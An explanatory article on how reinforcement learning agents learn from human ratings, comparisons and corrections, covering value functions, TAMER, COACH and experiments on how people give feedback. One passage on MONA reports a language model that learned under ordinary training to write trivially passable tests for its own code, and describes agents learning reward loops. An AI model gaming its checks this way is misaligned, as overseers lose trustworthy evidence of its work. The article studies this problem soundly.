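# Learning value functions from a limited number of human judgements in reinforcement learning

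## What a value function is and what people can tell an agent about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to make decisions by trying actions and seeing the results. A designer usually supplies a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after every action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. This works well in Go, where the rules define winning, but badly for a household robot, because nobody knows how to write a formula for moving considerately around people.

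People can often judge such behaviour even when they can neither define it nor perform it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares them to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help. Researchers have therefore built agents that learn from human judgements. But people answer slowly and get tired, while an agent may take millions of actions as it learns, so it matters a great deal what each answer is about. A person might judge only a move's immediate effect, or might judge the move in view of everything likely to come after it. The second kind of judgement is about what the field calls the move's value.

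### States, returns and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, which contains whatever matters for its next decision. It picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$, possibly with some randomness. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step on, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count, and when it is 0 only the immediate reward counts.

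Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines three quantities for any policy:

- The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.
- The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.
- The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the gain or loss from taking $a$ once instead of following $\pi$ all along.

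An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and its functions are written with a star: $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. The optimal advantage $A^*$ is 0 for the best action in a state. For a worse action it is negative, and its size is the expected return lost by taking that action.

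### A corridor with three cells

Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, with a goal to the right of C. The agent moves left or right, and moving left from A leaves it in A. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 10 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

We can compute the optimal values by working backwards. The best move from C gives an immediate reward of 10, so $V^*(C) = 10$. The best move from B gives a reward of $-1$ and takes the agent to C, so $V^*(B) = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. Similarly, $V^*(A) = -1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$. We can value wrong moves in the same way. Moving left from C gives a reward of $-1$ and takes the agent to B, for a total of $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$, which is 3.8 less than $V^*(C)$.

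| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ of right | $Q^*$ of left | $A^*$ of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.58 | −1.62 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4.58 | −3.42 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 6.2 | −3.8 |

Moving right has an optimal advantage of 0 everywhere. Note that in A and B the immediate rewards do not separate left from right at all, because both moves cost 1. The entire difference lies in what follows. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ would therefore have no reason to prefer either direction until it stood in C. With $\gamma = 1$ the advantages of moving left would be −1, −2 and −2, which is just a count of wasted moves. (Murphy works through a similar corridor in which moves are free. There $\gamma = 1$ makes every action worth the same, since the agent can always reach the goal eventually.)

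Advantages also depend on the baseline policy. Consider an agent that always moves left. It receives a reward of $-1$ at every step forever, so every cell has a value of $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$ under this policy. Moving right once from C now has an advantage of 20. Moving right once from B has an advantage of 0, because the agent would then move left again, back to B. Under the optimal policy, however, moving right from B is the best move. A person who calls that step "good" may have either baseline in mind, and researchers disagree about which one people use.

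The backward calculation is an instance of the Bellman update, which changes the value of an action to match its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning, the classic algorithm built on this update, moves the old value only part of the way towards the right-hand side each time. It also learns only from what the agent experiences, in the order it happens. In Murphy's example, the first run to the goal therefore corrects only the value of the last move, the second run corrects the move before it, and the starting cell's value isn't corrected until the third.

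### Ratings, comparisons and interventions

The simplest thing to ask for is a rating. The person watches the agent act and calls one action good or bad, or gives it a number. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, which Zhang and colleagues see as the main attraction. But the person needs an absolute standard, and a good-or-bad rating gives little information, since "bad" covers both the slip in A that loses 1.62 and the one in C that loses 3.8. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same trade-off for robots that work beside people, where binary ratings are quick and take little effort but the learner needs more of them.

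In an action comparison, the person decides which of two actions is better in the same state. They don't need a scale, but they have to picture two continuations, at least one of which has not happened, and their answer again doesn't show how much better the chosen action is. In much of the literature, people compare short clips of behaviour instead of single actions. Zhang and colleagues warn that comparing two clips may take more time or thought per answer, which would offset some of the benefit of asking less often. Someone also has to select pairs worth comparing.

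An intervention requires more work from the person, who has to supervise the agent, decide that something is going wrong, take over and do the task better. With a robot arm, this can mean pushing the arm onto another path. Learning methods then assume that the corrected path is better than the original, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains. In the corridor, a person who stops the agent in B and sends it right shows that going left was bad enough to interrupt and that going right is better.

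A correction gives the agent a lot of information, but the person has to keep watching to provide it. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which tells the agent how well it is doing, from corrective feedback, which tells it how to improve and relies more on human supervision. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes that corrective methods assume a teacher who can always correct bad behaviour, which may not be true of non-experts. Some less demanding methods need only the direction in which the action should change.

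### Two routes from answers to behaviour

The more common way to use people's answers is to estimate rewards from them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this formally. The learner fits an estimate of the person's reward function to the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest expected return under that estimate. In the corridor, the learner would first have to recover the rewards of −1 and 10, and the agent would still need Bellman updates to find its way.

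*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists practical reasons for fitting a reward function first. Engineers can test the fitted function on its own. The agent can keep practising on episodes that nobody has labelled, and the person does not have to be there all the time. A reward function can also stay correct when the environment changes. Suppose someone opens a door from the left end of A straight to the goal. The rule "moves cost 1, entering the goal earns 10" still holds, but a stored advantage of −1.62 for moving left from A is now badly wrong.

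The alternative is to fit values or advantages directly. TAMER, a method from 2009, treats a person's rating as a Q-value, and the later COACH treats it as an advantage under the agent's current policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that fits the optimal advantage to human preferences and then takes the highest-scoring action in every state, with no second phase of reinforcement learning. If the fitted advantages are exact, that phase would only waste computation and environment steps.

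*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) fits the policy directly to people's preferences, without learning a separate reward or value function. This is possible because it uses a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, where the optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. On simulated robot manipulation from camera images, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast.

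Treating fitted advantages as rewards can cause problems. Comparisons between two actions in a state fix only the difference between their advantages. If 3 is added to every advantage in the corridor, right still beats left by the same margin in each cell, so no comparison could reveal the error. The shift does not affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action. But if a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the shifted numbers as rewards, walking from A to the goal earns a discounted total of $3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13$, while bumping into the left wall forever, at 1.38 a time, earns 13.8, so the agent learns never to finish. Knox and colleagues trace this kind of failure to loops in the environment and show that it cannot arise if the highest fitted advantage in every state is 0.

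### Foresight in place of trial and error

An agent that moves at random from A takes 12 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time. In a corridor of 100 cells it takes 10,100, and until it reaches the goal, every move looks equally bad to the agent. A person who can see the goal can tell the agent which moves are better by giving one answer per cell, or far fewer if the agent generalises from one cell to the next.

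Ross and Bagnell built the AggreVaTe algorithm on this idea in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). It uses an expert's cost-to-go, which is the expected total cost if the agent takes an action now and the expert acts from then on. This is a Q-function with the sign reversed. The learner trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) constructed a problem on which learning from such an expert takes exponentially fewer samples than any reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL* (2022) also shows an exponential reduction in samples from a small number of queries, provided that the optimal values are linear in known features and the agent can reset the environment.

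These results apply to experts whose values are accurate or nearly so, and in practice the "expert" is often a program with access to the solution. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) shows that an agent which acts greedily on values that are off by $\epsilon$ can lose an amount on the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or ten times the error at $\gamma = 0.9$. Looking several steps ahead reduces the loss, but then the agent has to do part of the planning itself.

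So the person has to supply foresight, and some researchers prefer it that way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry that agents may learn multi-step schemes for earning reward that no human overseer would notice or endorse. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, the agent optimises only the reward for its current step, as if $\gamma$ were 0. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer must make without waiting to see the outcome. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward it was optimising than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

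The drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose merit the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An agent that depended on their ratings would have had no reason to learn it. Perfect foresight does not seem necessary, since noisy approval still worked well in the MONA experiments. Getting decent approval may be harder. The follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tried five ways of constructing the approval signal. Agents that relied on a learned signal failed to optimise the task fully, though they were trained for fewer steps than the original agents' roughly one million.

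### What an answer costs

A query is one request for a human judgement, and the query budget is the number of judgements that the learner may ask for. Simulated experience is much easier to collect. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), training a simulated robot for a million environment steps on a learned reward took around an hour. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality next to a robot and rate, with a thumb up or down, whether it kept enough distance. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. People whom the system prompted gave about 9 answers each, and people who chose when to answer gave about 5. Four prompted sessions, which could take up to an hour in total, would therefore yield about 37 answers.

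The comparison is a little unfair, since these people had another job to do and someone who only answered questions would get through many more. But that person would have to be enormously faster to close the gap. Researchers therefore try to label as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which people's preferences covered as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Some queries also take more of a person's time than others. *Beyond Labels* (2026) measures response time in seconds and finds that it rises with the number of items in the question.

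A physical robot takes environment steps in real time and can hurt someone. This is one reason developers commonly train in simulation before they bring people in, as Coroiu and colleagues report. Human answers are no easier to collect with a real robot, and prompting people more often may not solve the problem. In the crate experiment, prompts produced more answers with no detectable extra mental load, but the fewer answers that people volunteered were a better guide to how safe they had felt.

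## Deciding what a person's judgement measures

An agent in cell B of the corridor steps right, the person watching presses a key marked "good", and the software stores +1. The agent's designer has to decide what this number measures before the agent can learn from it. It could be the reward for that step, the return the person expects from there on, or the improvement over the agent's recent behaviour. Each requires a different calculation, and with the wrong one the agent can learn to avoid the goal the person is steering it towards. Comparisons and interventions raise the same question, but it is clearest with ratings.

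### Five readings of a rating

Let $f(s,a)$ be the number a person gives after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Researchers have used five models of this feedback. The table shows the numbers a perfectly consistent trainer would give in the corridor under each model. For the advantage over the current policy, we assume the agent always moves left.

| Reading | Formula | Right from B | Left from B | Right from C | Left from C |
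|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | $f = R(s,a)$ | −1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Optimal Q-value | $f = Q^*(s,a)$ | 8 | 4.58 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Optimal advantage | $f = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ | 0 | −3.42 | 0 | −3.8 |
| Advantage over the current policy | $f = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Noisy label | "good" with probability $1-\epsilon$ if $a$ is optimal, $\epsilon$ if not | mostly good | mostly bad | mostly good | mostly bad |

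If a judgement measures **immediate reward**, the learner has to work out the long-run consequences itself, so it uses the judgement in Bellman updates like any other reward. This makes the trainer's job easier, because they can ignore the future. But if the trainer was looking ahead, the learner counts future consequences twice, because it adds them to judgements that already include them.

**Optimal Q-value.** Under this interpretation, the trainer's marks already account for future rewards. The learner fits a function to the marks and takes the highest-scoring action in each state, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$. TAMER works this way. If the marks are actually immediate rewards, both moves from B get −1 and the agent can't tell which is better. Few people would

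 also rate actions by their $Q^*$ values. Moving right from A and moving left from C both have a $Q^*$ of 6.2, so the trainer would have to give the same mark to a correct move at the far end and a wrong turn beside the goal.

**Optimal advantage.** The learner again takes the highest-scoring action. Within a state, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ differ only by a constant, $V^*(s)$, so an agent that confuses them still acts correctly. It goes wrong if it uses advantages as the values of later states in a Bellman update, because the update needs $V^*$, which advantages leave out. Exact optimal advantages never exceed 0, so even the best action scores 0. A real trainer's +1 fits this reading only after the learner subtracts a constant, which may differ from state to state.

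A mark that measures **advantage over the current policy** goes out of date when the agent changes its behaviour, so the learner should not store it as a permanent value for the action. COACH instead uses each mark once, to make the action more or less likely in proportion to the mark. If the marks are actually fixed Q-values, COACH still works on average because it reinforces better actions more strongly. But every positive mark then makes the action just taken more likely, including the 4.58 for moving left from B, and the learner needs many marks to average out this effect.

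**Noisy label.** The mark is evidence about which action is right, and its size carries no information. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate policy and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{marks}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

With two actions, even odds at the start and $\epsilon = 0.1$, one "good" for moving right raises the probability that right is optimal to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.988. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes two methods of this family. Policy Shaping treats feedback as a label on the optimality of an action, and an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues also draws conclusions from a trainer's silence. These methods can fail when a trainer praises a second-best action because it is an improvement. The noise term $\epsilon$ does not correct for such errors,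 because they are systematic. Repeated praise therefore makes the learner more certain that the second-best action is optimal.

### Praise that adds up to a loop

Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every move right and −0.5 for every move left, and the designer treats these numbers as rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$. From B, walking to the goal earns $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. Stepping right to C, back to B, right again and so on forever earns

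$$\frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.89.$$

In C, entering the goal is worth 1. Going back is scolded but is worth $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.89 \approx 2.11$ overall, so the agent goes back. At $\gamma = 0$ it compares only the immediate 1 and −0.5 in each cell and walks straight to the goal. Its choice in C switches at a discount factor of about 0.82.

The trainer could break the loop by giving a penalty more negative than −0.71, or a reward of more than about 2.1 for the last step. But they would have to know the discount factor and do the algebra. At $\gamma = 1$ no final reward is large enough, because the agent gains 0.5 per lap and can keep going forever.

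In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits". As far as they knew, they were the first to connect them with human feedback. Their argument starts from people's tendency to praise more than they scold. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. Eight of them were training Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

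To see how this affects a learner, they modelled the feedback of each of 19 people who had trained a $\gamma = 0$ agent on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They then gave each model to a reinforcement learning algorithm as its reward function, at 15 discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Yet with every model the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, so the failure came from the reward being maximised and not from the algorithm.

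But those 19 people had trained a short-sighted agent and might have rated a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained the agent live. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell maze whose shortest route takes 19 moves. Each worker trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and 42 workers remained after exclusions. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ or $\gamma = 1$, but the difference from $\gamma = 0.7$ was not significant.

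Trainers adapted their feedback to the agent's discount factor. Every trainer of a $\gamma = 0$ agent praised more than they scolded, while most trainers at $\gamma \geq 0.99$ did the opposite. One remarked that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But adapting wasn't enough to prevent loops with a positive total, which appeared in the fitted feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who had mostly scolded.

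Shifting all the marks below zero gives the agent a reason to end the task quickly, even by falling into a pit. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, instead let the task continue. When the agent reaches the goal, it reappears at the start and goes on collecting praise. In the corridor, always moving right would then earn $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while shuttling between B and C would still earn only 2.89. With 107 trainers in the same maze, success no longer depended on the discount factor, as long as the factor was below 1.

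The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone started the agents that had mastered the maze from each of ten cells off the best path. Of the 19 trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found a detour, but none of the agents trained with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did. This is the advantage of a reward function described in the first section, and in this experiment ordinary people provided the rewards by pressing two keys.

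However, the agents in that experiment recalculated the values of all 30 cells about 40 times per move, which is infeasible in a large task. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on cells near the agent, as most practical algorithms do, the median time to the first success rose from 70 steps to 250. They attribute this to praise quickly raising the values of familiar cells while distant ones stay at their initial 0, so the agent keeps returning to where it has already been. For current applications, they recommend short-sighted learning.

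### Reward or message

The loops could be a mistake by people trying to design a good incentive, or people may never have meant their praise as a reward to accumulate. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They asked 39 people to each train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog made one move, and the person responded on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock through "doing nothing" to a few treats. The 24 moves covered every possible step on the grid, so the researchers could add up any person's ratings along any route.

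They chose a six-move circuit that runs along the path and returns to the start through the garden. People marked each move on a scale from −1 to 1. Their marks for the whole circuit totalled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total, so a dog that wanted treats would have kept circling and never gone indoors. People also thought that dogs care about later treats, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

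In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Its behaviour was scripted to improve until it was perfect on days six and seven, and on the last day it walked the circuit. The total was +0.67, smaller than in the first experiment, and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to say "that was correct", and expect the learner to want to be correct.

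*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to three sets of experiments. In the last set, people trained live learning algorithms, some of which treated the feedback as reward and some as a signal. Because the algorithms learned live, trainers could see when one had found a loop and stop rewarding it. They still showed a strong bias towards using feedback as a signal.

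These results count heavily against reading ratings as rewards for a far-sighted learner. They are less helpful in choosing among the other four readings, though they also rule out a literal $A^*$ reading, because exact optimal advantages are never positive and so cannot add up to a positive total around a loop. The label reading seems to fit best, but the first dog experiment only partly supports it. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their patterns of marks, 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the door. All but 5 of this second group had mentioned the house when asked about the task beforehand, so most of them had understood the goal. They seem to have been marking where the dog was allowed to go, which is a rule about places and fits none of the five formulas.

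### Praise for doing better than before

In the eight-day experiment, people praised correct steps less as the dog improved. Other researchers had also noticed that trainers give less feedback over time. People may get tired, or they may be praising progress, which stops once the dog knows the way.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment whose results fatigue could not explain. Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each worker then watched three runs and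 rated every step from −50 to 50.

The dog followed a script. In the first two runs its behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the third run every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the marks for the first step of that run, which was the same action in the same place for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean mark | Median mark | Standard deviation |
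|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People praised the same step after bad behaviour and criticised it after alright or good behaviour. Judgements in the "bad" group differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, though MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part. A reward, a $Q^*$, an $A^*$ or a label of optimality would have been the same in all three groups, so none of these can fully explain the judgements.

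MacGlashan and colleagues propose $A^\pi$ instead, and show that it reproduces three practices of good animal trainers. Good trainers give stronger feedback for bigger changes, taper off praise for behaviour the animal has learned, and reward a half-right action until the animal can do better. Suppose three actions in some state are worth 10, 6 and 2 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, $V^\pi$ is close to 2, so the middle action gets feedback of about +4 and the best about +8. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, $V^\pi$ is close to 10, so the middle action gets about −4 and the best about 0.

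The experiment supports the sign of this prediction better than its size. A dog that was alright three times in a row has neither improved nor got worse, so $A^\pi$ should be about 0. People gave it −18.3, which was significantly negative and, if anything, harsher than their mark for a good dog that had slipped. They may have been annoyed that the dog ignored their earlier marks, which it did because its behaviour was scripted. In the eight-day experiment, people's judgements were more positive than predicted. They kept praising correct steps after two perfect days, when the advantage of such a step is 0. People seem to judge behaviour against both a fixed standard and recent behaviour.

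A learner that treats such marks as fixed values can abandon a correct action. In the example with three actions, a learner that stores averages would record +4 for the middle action and +8 for the best. After two marks of 0 for the best action, its average falls to 2.7, and the agent goes back to the middle one. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used a burst of rewards to teach TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the stored value of staying below that of driving. COACH avoids the problem because any positive mark makes the action more likely. The researchers set up the failure deliberately, though,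 and the trainer in the robot study was one of the paper's authors, who knew which habits suited COACH.

### One learning rule for three kinds of feedback

If a designer cannot predict how people will rate, a learner that handles several kinds of feedback would be safer. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three kinds: the immediate reward; "policy feedback", which is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if not; and the advantage $A^\pi$. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two, because it omits the discount factor and so behaves as if $\gamma = 1$. In one small example, the agent should go right for a reward of 10 when $\gamma$ is below about 0.6 and left for a delayed total of about 14 when $\gamma$ is higher, but COACH would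 go left in both cases.

Their variant, E-COACH, makes two updates after each action:

$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f\,e$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $\alpha$ for the step size. Changing $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the latest action more likely. The trace $e$ adds up these gradients over the whole episode, so each mark $f$ gives credit to every action so far, and $\gamma^t$ reduces the weight of later marks.

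Under reward feedback, each action is credited with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. This sum estimates $Q^\pi$, so E-COACH becomes equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. Under advantage feedback, each action is credited with its own advantage and those of all later actions. The later advantages cancel on average, because an agent that follows its own policy has an average advantage of exactly 0. In both cases, Shah and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot that is not an optimum). The proofs assume that the trainer's feedback follows the formula exactly.

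Their argument for policy feedback treats the 1s and 0s as rewards. An agent that always matches the target earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and any mismatch removes a term, so the target policy is optimal. This holds if the run never ends. In the corridor, where the goal ends the task, a trainer who gives 1 for right and 0 for left creates another loop. At $\gamma = 0.9$, walking from B to the goal earns 1.9, while shuttling between B and C earns $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$. The proof does not cover tasks that end, which include most of the tasks people have used to study ratings.

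Shah and colleagues also ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 by 10 grid with each of the three kinds of feedback, using ten copies of each learner for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three, so the loop problem did not appear on this grid. TAMER did well under policy feedback, failed under reward feedback and had difficulty under advantage feedback.

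TAMER fails with rewards, as expected from the corridor example, because a $\gamma = 0$ learner cannot use marks that ignore the future. This should not worry designers much because, as Shah and colleagues note, people don't typically give one-step rewards. The result with advantages is less settled. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER had done well with this kind of feedback in earlier experiments. They also expected it to do well because the optimal action always has the highest advantage in a state, but this does not always hold under a poor policy. For the agent that always moves left, both moves from B have an advantage of 0, and moving right has the higher advantage only after the agent has learned to enter the goal from C. TAMER's performance may therefore depend on how quickly old marks lose their influence as the policy improves.

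There is no proof for Q-learning with advantage feedback. The feedback changes whenever the policy changes, which it does in response to earlier feedback. Shah and colleagues conjecture that carefully decreasing the learning rate would stabilise the process.

### A procedure for choosing

The instructions given to trainers narrow the choice, and a small pilot can test what people actually do with them.

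1. **Write down the question that the instructions put to the trainer.** "How good was the result of that step?" asks for a reward, and "How well placed is the agent to succeed after that move?" for a Q-value. "How costly was that mistake?" asks for $A^*$, "Is it doing better than before?" for $A^\pi$, and "Was that the right move?" for a label. Treat the answer as a hypothesis. The people in the first dog experiment all had the same instructions and still split into two large camps.

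2. **Show the same action after poor behaviour and after good behaviour.** If the marks differ clearly, use a method that lets old marks expire. In the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the "bad" and "alright" groups were about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A dozen people per group would detect a difference of that size about four times out of five.

3. **Collect marks for a few telling moves.** In the corridor, left and right from B have the same immediate reward, so a trainer who marks them differently is looking ahead. Left from C costs more than twice as much as left from A. If the marks reflect this, their size is worth keeping, and if people give both the same "bad", a label model loses nothing. Include some harmless but useless moves, to catch trainers who are marking what is allowed.

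4. **Add up the marks around every short loop.** If any total is positive and the task ends at a goal, do not use the marks as rewards with a high discount factor. Either set $\gamma$ to 0 or let the agent experience the task as continuing.

5. **If the pilot is inconclusive, fit the marks and take the highest-scoring action in each state, giving recent marks more weight.** This is correct for Q-values, optimal advantages and labels, and the weighting limits the damage if people are praising progress. It fails for true one-step rewards, which step 3 should have revealed.

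## Learning from ratings of single actions

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer marks the agent's behaviour by pressing one key for good and another for bad. TAMER fits a regression model, $\hat H(s,a)$, to predict the mark an action would get in a given state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark. Each key press moves the prediction a little closer to the trainer's mark.

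When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER leaves its model unchanged. It doesn't count the lack of a rating as a 0, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied and left.

The agent also never tries actions at random. Knox and Stone found that it didn't need to, because if a trainer keeps punishing a bad action, the agent's predicted rating for that action eventually falls below its prediction for another action, which it then tries. This fails if the trainer has never thought of the best action. The predictions can be quite inaccurate as long as they rank the actions correctly, which helps when there are few ratings to learn from.

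### A late key press in the corridor

People take time to react, and by the time they press a key the agent may be doing something else. TAMER therefore divides each mark among recent actions. The designer assumes a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

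which is the probability that the trainer meant this action. With a linear model, the learner adds up the features $\phi$ of the recent actions, weighted by credit, and corrects the weights $w$ in proportion to the error:

$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi(s_i,a_i), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

Here $h$ is the mark and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor moves every half second. The trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the range that Knox and Stone used for mountain car. The agent wrongly moves left from B and then starts to move right from A. The trainer presses "bad" 0.3 seconds into the second move. Each move has one weight, all weights start at 0, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The model predicts 0 and the mark is −1, so the error is −1.

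| Move | Seconds before the key press | Part within 0.2–0.6 | Credit | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from B | 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Right from A | 0.3 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

In B the agent now prefers to go right, as the trainer wanted. But in A, moving right has a score of −0.05 and moving left still has 0, so on its next visit the agent will walk into the wall. If it bumps into the wall twice before the trainer presses "bad" again, all the credit goes to moving left from A. The score for that move drops to −0.2, and the agent goes right instead. The trainer therefore has to give extra marks to correct misplaced credit, even when the method is working as intended.

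### Tetris in three games

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second and ratings are easy to assign. The instructions on the *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gave expected times of about 10 minutes for practice and 15 minutes for training. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Among methods that learned without a person and updated after every step, the best comparable one cleared 5 lines by then and needed about 120 games to reach 50.

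Algorithms that search directly for a good policy eventually did much better than the human-trained agent, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they took thousands of games to do so and made no progress in the first hundred or more. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better.

In mountain car, where the agent acts every 150 milliseconds, the advantage was smaller. Agents trained by 19 people beat a standard algorithm tuned for long-run performance over the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

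### The fitted function as a Q-function, and planning on top of it

TAMER needs no Bellman updates. If we treat predicted marks as rewards, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

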